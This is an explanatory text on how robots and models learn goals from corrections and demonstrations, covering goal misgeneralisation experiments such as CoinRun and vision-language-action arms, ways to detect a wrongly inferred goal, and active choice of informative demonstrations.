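Words can be useful after an attempt as well as before it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, which works without demonstrations. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, turns the user's instruction into a program that calls ready-made tools for finding, grasping and moving objects. The user watches the robot try and then corrects it, for example with "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". The model rewrites the program and saves the correction as a rule for later tasks.

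The experimenters tested ARCHITECT on eight real tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth into a triangle. After up to five attempts with corrections from an expert, its final programs succeeded in 81% of trials on average, compared with 38% when a vision-language model supplied the corrections. Code as Policies, an older method that writes a program from the instruction alone, succeeded in 18%, and pi0.5 in 36%. Neither of these systems received corrections, and Code as Policies also lacked some of ARCHITECT's other features, so the comparison between human and automatic corrections is better evidence of what the expert's words contributed.

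People noticed things the vision-language model missed, such as a gripper that let go of an object slightly too high above a surface. They also knew things a camera could not show, such as that a baseball might slip if the gripper closed too fast. Their corrections could be short because they referred to what the robot had just done. "A little bit more to the left" would mean nothing in a first instruction, before there was a grasp to compare it with.

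Chen and colleagues also asked six people to teach the robot to stand a cup on a table and then a box on a shelf. With the rules saved from the first task, people needed to give an average of 0.83 corrections per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 without them. When people could not correct the robot on the second task, it completed the task for four of the six with the saved rules and for none without them. The number of saved corrections seemed to matter, since the robot failed the second task for two of the three people who had corrected it only once on the first.

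## How can one tell whether the model has inferred the wrong goal?

A person can correct a robot only after noticing a mistake, but a robot that has inferred the wrong goal may make no mistakes in familiar surroundings. Suppose someone demonstrates five times which cup a robot should fetch for coffee. They want the cup nearest the sink, whatever its colour, but in every demonstration that cup is red. A robot that has inferred "take the red cup" will bring the right cup until a blue one is nearest the sink.

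### Typical misreadings

The redness of the cup is an accidental feature, one that accompanied the goal in every demonstration but wasn't part of it. A robot arm in *LTM* (2026) relied on such a feature, the number of objects left in a box, when it had to move between one and four objects out. Its policy, pi0.5, had no memory of what it had already moved, so it tended to keep picking until the box held about as many objects as were usually left in the training recordings. It succeeded in 11.25% of trials, compared with 82.5% for a version with a memory.

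A robot can also copy a movement that no longer has a purpose, like the gripper that closed on the empty spot where the salad dressing had been. When Zhou and colleagues left the bottle in place but replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. A learned goal can also include mistakes and stray remarks, although S1 did not repeat its demonstrator's accident with the egg. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of football tactics, one participant finished a round of feedback with "Okay, we can stop here". The system treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

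The third common misreading is missing a condition that stayed the same in every demonstration. Another participant in the football study showed how to lure a defender away by moving to the side of the pitch while staying near the teammate with the ball, and said to "move around here". The resulting program required only a position at the side, so it also allowed positions close to the goal and far from the teammate.

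The colour of the cup and the distance to the teammate both stayed the same throughout the demonstrations. The robot should ignore the colour and keep the distance, but nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes them. It has to rely on its prior, or on a further example in which one of them changes.

### CoinRun

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies a poor stand-in for the goal, like the faulty rewards in Hungry Thirsty. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct.

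The first clear experiments came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the experimenters put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

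The success rate is misleading because an agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline for picking up the coin in passing was 55.50%, and the agent did not turn aside for coins.

To test whether the agent was trying to run to the right or to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

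Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. Placing it at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomness helped further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues needed more variation. A mouse that had learned to reach cheese in the top right-hand corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region in training.

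The CoinRun levels already varied in obstacles and layout, but this did not help because the coin's position never changed. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise argues that, for robot data, more recordings reduce the problem only if they introduce the relevant variation.

It is hard to predict which accidental feature a system will pick up. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested 108 agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross, using 276 pairs of objects for each agent, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

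These agents' choices were also surprisingly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to score each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on one object and then another still preferred features of the first. Consistent behaviour is therefore no evidence that a system has learned the right goal.

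### Robot models in 2026

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent of a CoinRun test on six vision-language-action models. In scenes from LIBERO, they swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed it almost exclusively on the wrong object, which was now in the requested object's old position. The sixth, pi0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

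This result could mean that the arm does whatever task usually goes with the scene, or that it goes to where the object named in the instruction used to be. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still moved towards the location for the scene's original task, a pattern that *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had also reported. The other three models, pi0, pi0-FAST and (usually) pi0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

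The failure of pi0.5 is the most instructive, because the model did locate the moved object. Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the camera image the object's name was linked to through attention. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. But the instruction can influence the robot's actions by two routes, one through the image and one directly. The experimenters blocked each route in turn, using a stricter count that left out reaches with an ambiguous explanation:

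| Route blocked | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The image route guided the arm to the object, while the direct route pulled it back to the old position. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so testing the robot only in them would not have revealed the conflict.

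Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the effect of the first route and suppressed that of the second while the model generated its actions. This raised its success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

### Repairing programs for football tactics

These robots had learned their habits from large sets of recordings, but Kim and colleagues studied misreadings that arise from only two demonstrations. Twenty experienced football players each taught a tactic in a mixed-reality headset, among virtual teammates and opponents. They acted out the tactic and explained it aloud. A vision-language model turned the recordings into a program, which the system showed as a decision diagram and as performances by a virtual player.

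Participants scored the performances against a list of requirements to measure correctness. They also drew the diagram they had intended, and completeness was the share of its elements that appeared in the program's diagram. First attempts averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness, with wide variation between people.

The model generally picked up what people said but often missed what they only demonstrated, such as staying near the teammate. Ten participants had programs that scored above 80% on at least one measure. Nine of them had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had covered more than one possible outcome, such as what to do if a defender blocked the shot.

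Participants could then correct the program by commenting once on the diagram and once on the performances, but most made only one comment. Completeness improved by 16.7% on average (p = 0.03). Correctness improved by 6.9%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and became more variable. Seven of the 20 participants saw no improvement on either measure. Four of them had programs that got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system did not show which condition. Two others wanted a curved run, which the programming language could not express.

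Corrections helped, but one or two rounds did not reliably repair a program. The study had no group that gave another demonstration instead, so it does not show whether comments on the program work better than more examples.

### Watching new performances

The most direct check is to have the model perform the task in new scenes and let the user judge the results. This suits goals that are hard to describe, because the user only has to recognise a good result. With a generative model, producing 20 new layouts of shapes is also quick and harmless.

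A few good performances are weak evidence that an agent has learned the right goal. At the baseline rate of 55.5%, an agent that ignored the coin would still collect it in three random levels in a row about 17% of the time, and in ten in a row only 0.3% of the time.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, show how much difference the extra trials make. They wrote 1,600 ARC-style puzzles and tested models on ten new grids for each, about three to four times as many as usual. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63.48% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of the errors may have been slips in applying the correct rule, but someone who checked only one or two grids per puzzle would have greatly overestimated how reliably the models could apply that rule.

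The new scenes also have to differ in ways that would reveal a wrong goal. An agent that had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin would appear to succeed on ten CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. In the football study, participants watched only three or four performances, which might not have reached every branch of the program.

### Setting up a scene where the goals disagree

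One well-chosen scene can be more informative than many random ones. To test the coffee robot, the user could put a blue cup by the sink and the red one further away. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such test cases distinguishing levels.

An agent might fail in one of these scenes simply because it is incompetent. The paper therefore also checks how the agent does in ordinary levels, and how well it achieves the suspected wrong goal in the distinguishing ones. If the agent scores badly on the intended goal but well on the wrong one, it has not lost its skills.

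Langosco and colleagues made this distinction mathematically in a small grid by comparing a path's probability if the agent were seeking some goal with its probability under a policy with no goal. They found a probability of more than 0.99 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for the path of a policy that had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

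This check is limited because somebody has to think of the rival goal first. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not after the coin, but distinguishing "go right" from "go to the wall" required the test with the permeable wall. Sometimes the rival goal is also hard to define. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. "Collect keys" describes this behavior only roughly, since the agent did open chests along the way.

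### Having the model state the goal

A model that can write can describe the goal it has inferred, which may reveal a misreading that nobody thought to test for. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to solve 480 simple grid puzzles and state the rule for each. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

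In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule about which numbers occurred least often, and the rule happened to give the right answer. Checking only the answer would not have revealed the mistake. When the grids were written as numbers, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

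However, when the models received the grids as images and had no software tools, they got fewer than 7% of the answers right, although a substantial share of their rules were correct. In that case, poor performance did not mean that the model had inferred the wrong goal. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

A stated rule is useful only if the model acts on it. Beger and colleagues found that the model's answer matched its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. Robots may be less consistent. pi0.5 could locate the moved bottle, but its arm went elsewhere, so a correct report of the bottle's position would not have predicted the robot's movement.

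Asking the model to state its goal works least well for the goals that most need demonstrations. If a user has shown a robot how to fold a shirt in a way they cannot describe, the robot might report "fold the shirt neatly", which would fit the right goal and most of the wrong ones. An attempt to turn learned input vectors back into text lost nearly all of their benefit. Logical formulas are more precise, but people often accept formulas they should reject.

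### Asking for the most useful demonstration

The model can ask the user to demonstrate the task in a particular scene instead of describing its own guess to them. Because the user answers by showing, this works even if they cannot explain the goal.

The choice of examples also matters for language models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fit several rules with prompts whose examples fit only one. With the same number of examples, accuracy was higher when they fit only one rule. The gap generally widened as the number of examples grew from two to eight, so adding more ambiguous examples did not make up for the ambiguity.

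To choose a scene, the learner starts from its posterior over goals and calculates how much each possible demonstration would be expected to narrow it down:

expected information = H(action) − Σ P(goal) · H(action | goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will do, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the goal were known. The difference between them is how much the learner can expect to learn about the goal from what the person does.

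Suppose the coffee robot considers "red cup" and "nearest cup" equally likely, and the person takes the cup they want 90% of the time:

| Scene | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup nearest, blue cup further away | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Blue cup nearest, red cup further away | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
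| Three red cups, equally near | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |

The robot should ask about the second scene. It cannot predict which cup the person will take in the third scene, but the choice would not help it tell the two goals apart, because both allow all three cups.

An earlier method requested demonstrations wherever the person's actions were hardest to predict, even if those actions would reveal nothing about the goal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a grid with mud, water and lava, whose penalties the learner had to work out. One corner was a "jail" that nobody could leave, so every action there was equally good. The earlier method repeatedly requested demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on expected information found the best policy within ten demonstrations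 in all 16 runs. One of them asks only about uncertainty that could change the robot's behaviour. If the robot already avoids lava, for example, it does not need more demonstrations to work out the exact penalty.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how many demonstrations such a method can save. The learner had 100 small mazes with different walls but the same three goals, whose rewards it did not know. In each round it chose a maze, and a simulated expert walked through it once. When the learner chose the most informative maze each time, its performance in its worst maze was as good after 20 demonstrations as it was after 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.

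The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered randomly in these mazes, which showed that no place it could reach was better than any other. In a separate experiment, every setting revealed the same information about the reward, so choosing between them gave no advantage.

Both experiments used simulated experts, and the learner knew how reliable the experts were and had a complete description of the possible rewards. A coffee robot that considered only a cup's colour and distance could ask an excellent question about them and still infer the wrong goal if the person always took the cleanest cup.

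Real people also find some requests harder to answer than others. Hou (2025) notes in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* that switching back and forth between different situations tires teachers and can introduce errors into their demonstrations. When Hou's system asked for demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty, teachers spent significantly less time and had fewer failed attempts.
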